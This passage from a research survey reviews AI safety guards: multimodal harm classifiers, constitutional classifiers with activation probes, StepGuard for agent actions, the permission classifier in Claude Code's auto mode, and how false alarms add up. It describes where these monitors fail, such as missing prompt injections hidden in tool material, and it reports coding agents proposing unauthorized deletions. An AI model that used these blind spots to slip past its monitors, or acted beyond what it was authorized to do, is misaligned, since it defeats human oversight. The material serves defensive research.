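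Videos sent without any text were the hardest for most models. On average, models caught 42% of the harmful ones, compared with 86% to 90% for text, images or audio alone. Two models not in the table caught nearly all of them, but they also flagged about half of the blank videos in another test.

Fine-tuning general models as guards helped them detect harm but increased some kinds of false alarm. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-Omni and MiniCPM-o caught more harmful videos even though their training data contained none. But after fine-tuning, MiniCPM-o flagged 96% of requests whose audio had been replaced by silence, up from zero. It probably learned to associate the format of the request with harm. Testing a new guard on blank inputs takes little effort and would catch this.

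### Extending constitutional classifiers

The original constitutional classifiers judged the request and the reply separately, but some replies look harmless without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore uses a single classifier that reads the reply in the context of the request while the model is still writing. Human testers found about half as many serious failures per attempt in the new system. That comparison rests on 13 failures of the old system and 2 of the new one, so chance could explain much of the difference.

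The new classifier cost about 50% more to run, and they reduced the cost in two ways. First, they had a small classifier check every conversation and pass only the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a larger one. Then they added a probe, a simple formula that reads the chat model's own activations. At each token $t$, it computes a score and averages it over the last $M$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\big(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\psi}_{t-k} + b\big)$$

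Here $\boldsymbol{\psi}_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned during training. Averaging keeps a single odd token from triggering an alarm. The chat model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation.

The finished system screens all traffic with the probe, then checks suspicious conversations with the probe and a separate classifier combined. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic. The first generation raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. The improvement is large, even though the two measures differ slightly.

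These classifiers screen text for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A vision-language model also has activations for image tokens, so a probe could in principle cover images if its training data included them. ShieldGemma 2 already uses a similar method for images. Its developers started from written policies, generated about 10,000 images for each, and had a Gemini model label them. They added images from the web, which should help the classifier handle real photographs.

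### Guards for agent actions

Classifiers built for chat do poorly on agents when the danger arises partway through a task. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested safety classifiers on records of complete agent runs. Llama Guard 3 had an average F1 of 16% and Qwen3-Guard 19%, compared with 83% for their own 4-billion-parameter classifier and 84% for GPT-5.4.

The chat guards did much better when the user's request was harmful. On single steps from such tasks, they scored 82% and 77%, slightly above StepGuard's 75%. On steps from AgentDojo, where the danger comes from instructions hidden in material the agent reads, they scored 26% and 0%. A chat guard can still be useful for screening requests, but a developer shouldn't expect it to judge actions.

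To train StepGuard, Zheng and colleagues generated runs that share a history and then split. In one version the agent takes an unsafe action, in another it declines, and in a third it finds a safe way to continue. They also generated harmless tasks that use the same tools, so that the guard wouldn't learn to treat a tool as dangerous in itself.

After this training, the guard blocked too many safe actions. They corrected it with a version of GRPO that multiplies each advantage by a weight $\omega$:

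$$\omega_{\text{safe}} = 1+\lambda\max(-\Delta,0), \qquad \omega_{\text{unsafe}} = 1+\lambda\max(\Delta,0)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the guard's accuracy on safe actions minus its accuracy on unsafe ones, adjusted for a target gap, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. If the guard is right about 70% of safe actions and 90% of unsafe ones, and the target gap is zero, $\Delta$ is −0.2. With $\lambda = 2$, safe actions count 1.4 times as much. The correction narrowed the accuracy gap from 13 points with ordinary GRPO to 8. On two benchmarks, the finished guard cut successful attacks on an agent by 77%, while the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell by 2.8 points.

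Safety guards can raise more false alarms on an agent's plans than on its perceptions. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards for agents that act in physical surroundings. Llama Guard raised false alarms 2.7% of the time when it checked the agent's perceptions and 18.4% when it checked its plans, probably because action verbs in a plan sound risky out of context. Adding the camera image lowered another guard's false alarms from 26.8% to 18.1%, but images also let more attacks through, so they may have mostly raised the threshold for flagging an input.

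### Deciding what the user authorized

An action can also be unsafe just because the user didn't authorize it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. The classifier skips actions that only read files or edit files within the project. For other actions, it receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve a bad action, or the tools' outputs, which could contain planted instructions. A quick first stage is biased toward blocking, and a second stage reasons about the actions the first one flagged.

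| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Unauthorized actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 simulated leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most false alarms but let more unauthorized actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

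People did worse in a later experiment, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6% rejected a clearly dangerous command planted among ordinary ones, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts.

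An independent test was much less favorable. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*) gave three coding agents tasks such as deleting old files or canceling jobs, and recorded what each agent's own classifier decided. The last two columns show the results when they resubmitted the same actions with a sentence added to the request saying which objects the agent could change.

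| Agent | Unauthorized actions approved | Authorized actions blocked | Approved, with scope stated | Blocked, with scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% | 20% | 2% |

With the original requests, none of the classifiers blocked unauthorized actions significantly more often than authorized ones. But 132 of the 143 unauthorized actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' outputs. For example, a user asked for old files to be deleted without specifying that this meant only their own files. These figures therefore partly measure how well a classifier guesses unstated rules, while Anthropic's 0.4% comes from everyday use.

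Stronger classifier models didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 1 of 24 unauthorized actions, compared with 10 for the default model, but only because it refused to complete the second stage and the software treats a refusal as a block. More context helped only when the rules were explicit. For example, knowing who owns a file is useful only if the classifier also knows whose files the agent may delete. Across several models given the same test, adding the tools' outputs raised the miss rate from 58% to 62% with the original requests, but lowered it from 9% to 2% when the scope was stated.

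Stating the scope also changed what the agents tried to do. When Yang and colleagues reran the 128 tasks with the scope stated, none of the three agents proposed an unauthorized action. Asking the user one question about scope may therefore help a developer more than a better classifier would.

### How false alarms add up

A classifier that checks every frame or action has many chances to make a mistake. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts a safe run as a false alarm if the guard flags any step in it. If each check has a false-alarm rate of $p$ and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

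$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

| Number of checks | $p = 0.1\%$ | $p = 0.4\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 8% |
| 100 | 10% | 33% |
| 250 | 22% | 63% |
| 600 | 45% | 91% |

A ten-minute video checked once per second has 600 frames. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame, 45% of harmless videos of that length would have at least one flagged frame. For an agent whose task needs 250 checked actions, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action means a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a rate of about 0.004% per action, a hundred times lower.

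The independence assumption makes these figures too high in most cases. Neighboring frames look alike, so a classifier tends to make the same mistake on all of them or on none. If the ten-minute video consists of 20 shots and every frame in a shot gets the same verdict, there are effectively 20 checks, and the chance of at least one false alarm falls from 45% to 2%. Errors on agent actions also cluster, since a task that requires many deletions may trigger the classifier repeatedly while most other tasks never do. Clustering doesn't change the average number of false alarms, which at 0.4% is still one per 250 actions. Developers should therefore measure false alarms per video and per task, as well as per frame and per action.

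Averaging scores over several frames, as the constitutional probe does over tokens, would reduce isolated errors, but it could also make the classifier miss harm that appears only briefly. How much damage an error does also depends on what happens next. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try a safer approach, and the software prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The same error rate would do far more damage in a video service that discards the whole clip after one flagged frame.
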